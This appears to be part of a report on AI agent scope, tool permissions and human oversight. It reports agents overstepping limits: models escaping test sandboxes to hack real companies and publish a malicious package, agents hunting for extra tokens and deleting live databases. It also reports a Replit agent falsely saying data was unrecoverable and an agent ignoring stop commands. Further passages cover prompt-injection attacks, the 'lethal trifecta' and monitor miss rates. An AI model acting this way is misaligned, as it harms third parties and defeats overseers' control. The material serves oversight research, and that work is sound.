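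Claude Mythos 5 affected the most systems. In the exercise, it found instructions for employees of a made-up company to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the company's database.

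Taking down the package prevented further installations but didn't undo anything on those 15 systems. When the agent uploaded the package, it didn't know that the security company existed. Porter and colleagues' grades cover only the environment a system can perceive, so they would leave this company out. Scope has to include the company because the agent's action affected it.

Other companies had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's model got into three companies' systems in May using credentials it guessed or found in public sources. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. A Meta model exploited a security flaw in an outside service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular attributed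 that case to the same open connection and said it didn't involve a sandbox escape.

In other tests, people knew about the internet connection but meant agents to use it only in limited ways. The UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access to download tools. OpenAI (2026) explains that the prompt listed the simulated networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify how agents were allowed to use the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A document that recorded the internet access would have been correct, but anyone who graded the environment's breadth by the networks agents were authorised to attack would have graded it far too low.

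OpenAI's models also escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated, even though no connection had been left open by mistake. According to Anthropic's July report, they exploited a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Checking the settings probably wouldn't have revealed this route. The case shows that scope depends partly on capability, since a sandbox that holds a weaker model may not hold a stronger one.

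### Grading from configuration documents

Irregular's tests had internet access, and agents used it to reach other companies' live systems. Anyone who classified the tests from a description of their intended configuration would have wrongly called them offline containers.

Anthropic's first search for such cases was incomplete too. In July it reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have got online, and found three incidents. It missed another group of runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

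Reading an application's code only partly shows how broad its environment is. Cihon and colleagues found it hard to judge consistently how constrained an environment was, because some applications could gain wider access by calling other systems.

Trying to open an outward connection from inside the sandbox is a more direct method. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and it also wants them to have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Such a search can still miss an opening, but it doesn't depend on anyone's description of the environment.

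Uneventful runs are much weaker evidence that a sandbox is closed than a simple connection test, which would probably reveal an open sandbox in seconds. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even if the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a team that ran 1,000 simulations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no incident.

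The results of a check can also go out of date. Irregular chose a company name it believed was fictional, but the name matched a real domain. Irregular points out that people create new domains all the time, so a name that is unused when a test is designed may belong to someone by the time the test runs. A classification should therefore include the date and method of the last check, and note which details come only from documents.

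A classification should also record how many restrictions would have to fail before an agent could reach more than its environment is meant to allow. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one restriction, the configuration of the environment. When it later reviewed its internal tests, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.

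The prompt can add some protection if the other restrictions fail. Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the second sentence is false, but the first still prohibits the model from using it.

### How often agents use an opening

An opening in a sandbox causes harm only if an agent uses it, and models differ greatly in how often they do. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

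Anthropic also simulated a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would act in a real one.

Replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model makes an agent less likely to use an opening but doesn't close it.

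## Tools, permissions and how they compound

An agent affects its environment only through tools, so anyone estimating its scope can begin by listing its tools and what its permissions let it do with them. This list usually understates what the agent can reach, because the agent can use some permissions to gain others.

### Classes of tool access

Most tools let an agent do one or more of six things.

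| Class | Example from the date repair | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opening the failing test | The text may contain a password or an attacker's instructions |
| Write | Changing the function that prints the date | People can usually undo the change if they kept the earlier version |
| Send | Asking for help on a public forum | Nobody can take the message back once a stranger has read it |
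| Spend | Renting a faster server for the tests | The charges may continue after the run |
| Run code | Running the test | The code can do anything that the machine and its stored passwords allow |
| Change permissions | Creating a new key for the live system | The key may allow everything above, and it still works after the run |

Existing platforms use similar classes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, labels every action as listing, reading, tagging, writing or managing permissions. GitHub, where developers store and share code, has five roles that run from "read" to "admin". Neither has a separate class for sending messages or spending money, which matter a good deal for an agent that handles email or purchases.

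Parkinson and colleagues suggest scoring such classes as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. On this scale, reading every patient's medical record would score lower than correcting a typo in one. They deliberately leave confidentiality out of the score and handle it with a separate rule about combinations.

### How Claude Code checks an action

According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a permission system comes down to what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example of a widely used harness with rules for both.

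Users can write rules that allow an action, deny it or make the agent ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority. If a developer denies all AWS commands but allows the one that lists stored files, the agent still can't list the files.

If no rule matches, the result depends on the mode. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

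Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, run without review by a classifier, as do actions the user's rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, because developers can review and reverse them with version control, which stores earlier versions. The classifier reviews everything else, including commands, web requests, edits outside the project and starting other agents.

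In the date repair, the agent could therefore read the test and change the date function without review. Running the test would require a command, so the classifier would check it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It compares each call with more than 20 default rules about what to block. Its decision also depends on the action's likely consequences. For example, copying code to a private repository (a project's shared store of code) may be routine, but copying it to a public one may be a leak.

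In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but counted something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

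### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that a person or program should have only the permissions the job requires. Security engineers have long applied it to staff accounts and ordinary software, whose jobs change slowly.

Agents switch tasks much more often. Parkinson and colleagues describe a user who connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The user asks for a summary of the open problem reports in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. But the token covers every repository the user can access and unlocks roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the user may next ask the assistant to repair a failing build, which requires writing code.

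People can grant broad permissions at the start or approve each addition, but both approaches have drawbacks. Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions instead. An agent would begin with a small set and borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and the model would have access to the amount while planning, so it could choose a route that uses less or return permissions early. They haven't yet tested how well this works.

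Delegation makes the principle harder to apply. An agent that passes part of a job to another agent may also pass on its own permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that permissions should shrink at each handover, so that an agent asked only to summarise a document doesn't inherit the right to change it.

### The reachable set

Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as everything it can make its deployment do at a given moment, including actions that use any password or tool server it can reach. An agent's reachable set also includes what it could gain later by using its current permissions.

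To find the reachable set, begin with the permissions that people have granted. Add everything the agent could obtain by using them, then everything it could obtain by using the larger set, and repeat until nothing new appears. In symbols, let R₀ be the granted permissions and let N(R) be whatever an agent with set R could obtain in one step. Each round computes

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ N(Rₙ),

where ∪ means combining two sets. The process ends when Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ. Mathematicians call such a result a fixed point, because another round leaves it unchanged. If the list of possible permissions is finite, the process has to end, since every round before the last adds at least one of them.

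Suppose an agent can edit a repository and start its automatic build, which runs on a company server. The build assembles the program, runs its tests and, if they pass, sends the program to the live system. The agent can therefore change the live system through the build, even though nobody has given it access to that system.

| Round | What the agent can newly do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Edit the repository and start the build | People granted both permissions |
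| 1 | Run any command on the build server | The build runs the tests, and the agent can rewrite them |
| 2 | Read the deployment key | The build server stores it |
| 3 | Put any program into the live system | The live system accepts the key |
| 4 | Read and change customer records | Programs in the live system can use the database password |
| 5 | Nothing | No further permission is within reach |

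Permission to edit the program and permission to start the build together lead to four more permissions, though neither is enough by itself. An agent that can only start the build sends out a program that people wrote, while one that can only edit has to wait for somebody else to start the build, and that person can read the edits first. Someone who reviews permissions one at a time could reasonably approve both without noticing what they allow in combination.

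The calculation also helps test a proposed limit. Suppose the company moves the deployment key to a separate server that runs no tests. The agent can no longer read the key, but it can still reach the live system, because the new server deploys any program that passes the tests, including one the agent has altered. If the company also requires a person to approve each deployment, the agent can't get past round 1 without that person's help.

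Real services have similar gaps. Railway, a software hosting company, lets administrators mark an environment as restricted. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, other team members then can't view its settings or logs, but they can still trigger a deployment by uploading code. A deployed program normally needs those settings to run, so a member could presumably deploy one that reveals them.

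Claude Code's exemption for edits inside a project is based on the assumption that people can undo them. That assumption can fail when an edit leads to an automatic build. The classifier might still stop the step that triggers the build, but only if it can predict from the agent's tool calls what the build server will do.

### Command-line access

Withholding an agent's file-editing tool usually achieves little if the agent can still run commands, because commands can also edit files. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an agent can do through a command line: inspect folders, change files, run programs, install software, start services, read logs and connect to other machines.

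In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by listing 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and working out which ones each of three coding agents could bring about under different settings. In OpenCode's planning mode, the main agent can't use the ordinary editing tool, but it can still run commands and delegate work to other agents that edit files. OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in normal mode.

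The planning mode of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, removes command-line access, which reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. Both products call the mode planning, so the name doesn't reliably indicate what an agent can do in it.

Limits outside the command line can still hold. The agent in set-up 3 can run nearly any program by writing it into a test, but it can't reach anything outside its offline container unless it escapes. The agent in set-up 4 therefore differs from it mainly in having a network connection and a live key, and command-line access makes little difference.

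People also have to check which actions each limit covers. A University of Vermont guide explains that Claude Code's sandbox restricts commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files. Permission rules cover that tool. A rule that stops the tool from opening a password file doesn't automatically stop a program that the agent runs from opening the same file.

Many users have themselves removed the check on commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets the agent run at least some commands without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files or starts other programs, so allowing any use of an interpreter is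 nearly the same in practice as allowing any command.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had let the agent run almost anything, and in the second, about 24% had. Either way, a rule that names a single program often permits as much as one that allows everything.

Another setting skips permission checks entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with it on. Auto mode now ignores rules that allow any command or any use of an interpreter, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

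### Deployment rights

An agent with deployment rights can cause effects that outlast its run. In set-up 4, for example, a faulty program keeps sending customers the wrong dates after the agent has stopped. Agents can also cause lasting effects without deploying a program, by scheduling a command to run every night or adding a key that lets someone log in later. Claude Code's classifier blocks both actions by default.

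A developer who runs an agent on a laptop mostly risks their own work, but a bad deployment can interrupt the work of customers and colleagues who never chose to use the agent and don't know it is involved. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 groups of containers on the company's shared computers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

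Organisations should record deployment rights separately from other write permissions. Someone can reject a change that an agent only proposes, but if the agent can deploy the change itself, others may depend on it before anyone has reviewed it.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people create and host software online. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, and had repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The agent then wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually.

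The agent could run database commands, which it needed for development. The development version and the live app also shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so any command meant for test data could change live data. Telling the agent to stop didn't reduce what it was able to do.

Replit then separated the two databases. According to its documentation, Replit now automatically points the database address in an agent's sessions to the development copy. An agent can still delete everything in that copy, but customers won't notice.

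In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live system behind DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers, networks and databases. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists what it manages. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that a second website shared the platform's Terraform set-up. Claude Code had advised against sharing the set-up, which saved perhaps $5–10 a month.

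Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the live system as if it didn't exist and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to delete the duplicates, then copied over an archive containing the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then ran a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, which removed the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. AWS found a surviving backup that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

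Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. The mistake could do so much damage because the agent had command-line access and cloud credentials for both projects, which put the live platform in its reachable set from the start. The state file gave the agent no new permissions, but it made a clean-up command delete the platform. Grigorev now personally runs all Terraform commands, keeps backups outside Terraform's control and is considering a separate cloud account for development.

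During a run in April 2026, an agent found an access token that gave it permission to delete a company's database. The company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental companies and kept its database on Railway. Abdelwahab, who writes for Railway, reports that the token was on the user's machine and that the agent used it to delete the database while trying to fix something unrelated. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could delete data.

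Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered the whole account. Users could undo such a deletion within 48 hours if they made it on Railway's website, but deletions requested with a token took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay in both cases. A careful list of what PocketOS meant its agent to do would still have missed this way of deleting the data. To find it, PocketOS would have had to search the machine for tokens and check what each one could do, regardless of its intended purpose.

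### Private data, untrusted text and outward communication

These deletions were accidents, but a broad reachable set also gives attackers more to exploit. Parkinson and colleagues cite a case in which someone hid an instruction in a public GitHub repository. An agent read it, then used the access granted by a single token to open its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

The attack works only if the agent reads text that an attacker can influence, such as a web page, has access to private data, and can send information out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops this kind of data theft.

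Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" recommends that an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. It also defines the third property more broadly, to include changing things as well as sending information. An agent that reads customers' emails and can look up and delete their accounts breaks the rule even if it can't contact anyone, because a malicious email could make it delete an account.

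The limit has to cover the whole session because withdrawing a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read. An agent that opens a customer list and then loses access to it still has the list in its context, the text that the harness gives the model at each step. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count every property that an agent has had since its session began. Their proposal multiplies the cost of borrowing permissions by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session would include if the request were granted. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request.

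Private data can also leak without an attacker, like the payroll data that three agents passed to a customer. In an example from *ChainCaps* (2026), a single agent with permission to read salaries and send messages sends the salaries to people who shouldn't see them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) defines the general problem as a sequence of actions that each pass their own check but together break a policy. *ChainCaps* proposes attaching limits to the data itself, so that a summary containing salaries can't go anywhere the salaries couldn't.

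The main difficulty with these rules is that useful agents often need all three properties. A coding agent may have to read documentation on the web, work with private code and upload its changes. Anthropic has tried to make this combination safer instead of forbidding it. It commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode.

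That is a strong result, but it seems mostly due to the models. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average. The test used 72 attacks, so it could easily have missed a rare kind that works. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against an older Claude model, while a determined attacker would refine them against the one in use.

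Willison (2026) writes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that he would like independent confirmation, and he describes an attack that might still work. A software package includes instructions to download some files before running its tests, but the download tool is malicious. This could look like ordinary development to the classifier. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded.

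### Permissions that agents never use

One objection is that a reachable set overstates risk, because agents never use most of it. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. In another study, 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, and presumably few of them caused serious harm.

Counting the outcomes an agent can bring about can also miss important differences. Chen, Jing and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could bring about 597 of their 599 outcomes in its standard mode and all 599 with full access. But in standard mode, 279 of those outcomes also need a reviewer's approval, while none do with full access.

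A reachable set doesn't show how likely anything is, as the objection says, but that is a weaker reason to leave unused permissions in place. Most of the low usage figures come from people and fixed programs, which tend to do the same work every day, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it. In tests cited by Parkinson and colleagues, which covered 544 situations, six of eleven models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) adds that models do this more often after a temporary failure.

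Anthropic has also seen agents in its own work seek more access than their tasks needed. One agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Another had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account.

Rare events also add up. If an agent misuses a permission once in 10,000 runs, a company that runs it 1,000 times a day should expect a misuse about every ten days. Past frequency is even less reassuring when an attacker is involved, because the attacker can target a permission the agent has never used.

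Usage records are still useful for finding permissions that a company could remove with little loss, such as one an agent hasn't used in six months. But six months without use is poor evidence that a permission is safe to keep.

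## How much control people keep

Retained control is people's power to set limits before an agent runs, approve its actions just before they happen, interrupt it while it works, and undo the result afterwards. In the date repair, the developer could withhold the live key, ask to see each command before it runs, stop the agent if it opens the wrong file, or restore the earlier version of the program.

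One power can partly make up for another. Approving each step adds little if a developer can easily undo everything an agent does, but when nobody can undo an action, people have to prevent it or catch it in time.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers and describes four similar activities: configuring the agent beforehand, planning the work with it, watching it, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched an agent work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. One found that correcting an agent during a run didn't get it back on track, so would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, which can reveal mistakes that need undoing but doesn't reverse them.

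Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed a broader group of software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents when necessary, 52% check the result at the end, about half set limits beforehand, and 40% let the agent run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and their behavior was self-reported.

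### Real and nominal powers

A person's power over an agent is real if using it would change what happens, and nominal if it exists in the settings or the instructions but wouldn't work in time.

In February 2026, the safety researcher Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the text it gave to the model. The instruction to wait was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue told it to stop three times from her phone within about two minutes, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

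Yue's apparent controls (a set limit, the right to approve deletions, and a way to interrupt) all depended on the model reading a message and obeying it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that they work whatever the model does. It also makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects there.

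A working stop button is useful only if somebody presses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping a system also requires authority to stop it and evidence that somebody should. In one of the paper's examples, a man was caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. Evidence that an AI agent should be stopped can be much harder to see. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI took four days to trace the activity to its own agents.

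Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 for analysis, and found that nothing was stopped in about 80% of those. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical means in cases involving agentic systems, and mostly a person with the legal authority in cases of economic or informational harm. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, because an agent stopped early enough may never appear in a collection of harmful incidents.

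According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), undoing an agent's change exactly requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and a change that nobody outside has seen or acted on. An undo command guarantees none of these. In the paper's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased legitimate changes that someone had made since. Merging the two versions kept those changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edit, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

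Researchers have paid little attention to people's ability to undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a mechanism for rolling back an agent's decisions or their effects in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the agent's own software, such as a payment.

### Five user roles

Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role. Each role leaves the user different powers.

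| Role | What the user does | What the user can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and asks the agent for help with parts of it | Starts or approves every action |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any point |
| Consultant | Gives advice while the agent plans and does most of the work | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
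| Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck or needs consent | Chooses beforehand which actions need approval, then approves or rejects them |
| Observer | Reads a log of what the agent does | Can only switch the agent off |

Approval changes most between the consultant and approver roles. A consultant comments on the plan and can redirect the work. An approver may see the plan but isn't asked about it, and the agent contacts them only when, for example, it needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer isn't asked anything, because the agent has no way to ask questions.

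The roles don't determine whether anyone can undo the result. An observer can throw away everything an agent produced in an offline container, but even an operator who approved every step can't take back an email sent to a customer. Feng and colleagues make a related point when they suggest that an agent with only an observer may be justified in a closed environment.

They also doubt that a user's approval always means much. A bored user may approve actions without reading them, and an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could gradually persuade such a user to approve riskier ones. If an agent needs only one easy approval to act, they argue, it is about as risky as an agent that never asks.

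### Control in the four set-ups

Nobody approves individual steps in any of the four versions of the date repair, but people still keep very different amounts of control.

| Set-up | Setting limits | Approving | Interrupting | Undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Script, offline | Real: people wrote every step | Real: someone can approve the whole script once | Real, but rarely needed | Real: delete the container |
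| 2. Script, live key | Real: people wrote every step | Real, if the reviewer also reads the settings file | Mostly nominal: the script may finish before anyone notices a problem | Partial: customers may already have used the program |
| 3. Agent, offline | Real for what it can affect, but not for which steps it takes | Real at the end, if the developer reviews the repair before using it | Real, but rarely needed | Real: delete the container |
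| 4. Agent, live key | Mostly nominal: the request doesn't restrict the key | Absent | Partial: stopping the agent doesn't withdraw a program it has deployed | Partial: the agent may also have damaged the backups |

In set-up 2, people can lose the power to interrupt even when they know every step. The script might test and deploy the program in a minute, while the first complaint about a wrong date might arrive the next morning. The developer's best chance to prevent the problem is to read the script and check the address it deploys to before running it.

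In set-up 3, the developer has little control over how the agent works but a lot over whether its repair is used. The agent can try twenty bad edits, and none of them matters unless the developer copies it out of the container. This control depends on how carefully the developer reviews the repair. If the developer checks only that the test passes, they will approve a repair even when the agent made the test pass by changing it.

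Set-up 4 has no such point of review. Prompting the developer before every command would let them refuse a bad deployment, but they might miss it because its prompt could look much like the fifty before it.

### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions. Most of these actions are probably safe and a careful person would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

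To test this directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% with the automated check alone to 89.6%.

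The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Similarly, 34% of practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar ones.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may not have known which commands were normal in that setting. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to explain. Still, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often an experienced engineer would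 refuse a command that threatened a system they were responsible for.

The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each side caught. A check that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless, so the result has to be read alongside the low false-alarm rate that Anthropic found in a separate test.

Then, from May to June 2026, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Actions that scored at least 7 on a harm scale of 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as seriously harmful. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto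 mode.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment but provides weaker evidence of causation. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than average, and they depend on a model's grades.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single-action prompts. Plans give them more to judge and come up less often. But many rejections may have nothing to do with danger, since a user can dislike a safe plan. Approving a plan also gives users less control if the agent then departs from it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, which is justified only if something makes the agent follow the plan.

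### Rules set beforehand

Standing rules could spare people many of these prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

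One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. People in the remaining group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those who had help from the model. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead among the people who set rules, "allow" rules let through 15, and people approved the other 133 themselves. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. "Never" rules blocked everything they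 covered, but people chose only 16 of them.

Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control is weak evidence of having it. The comparison between groups is somewhat uncertain because recruitment later added people only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random, and because the difference between that group and the group with the model's help was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed.

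The people who decided on every action did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language that named the data, recipient or amount involved. The two studies' tasks and participants differ too much to attribute the gap to the prompts alone, but it suggests that approval can work better when prompts are few and describe consequences instead of commands.

### Anthropic's study of real use

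Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people supervised agents before auto mode became the default. It drew on data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but this covered only one product, used mainly for programming. The API data covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could study only one tool call at a time. For privacy reasons, Claude did most of the classifying, and staff couldn't inspect the underlying data.

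Anthropic measured how long agents run alone by timing turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Growing trust and more ambitious tasks may have contributed. Turn length is a rough measure, though, since a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Data from Anthropic's own staff also suggests that Claude was working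 with more autonomy. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

These figures are already dated. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Some of that increase is expected, since auto mode removes most of the prompts that used to stop Claude.

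Experienced users approved fewer actions individually and interrupted Claude more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting that Claude identified are mostly not about danger. In 32% of interruptions, the largest share, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Also, once the approval prompts are gone, users have to interrupt to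 make some corrections that a new user would make by refusing a prompt. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean that people are watching more closely.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful because they give people a chance to decide, but people don't control whether they are asked. That depends on the model identifying when to ask.

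Claude rated 998,481 API tool calls on a scale of 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores.

| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
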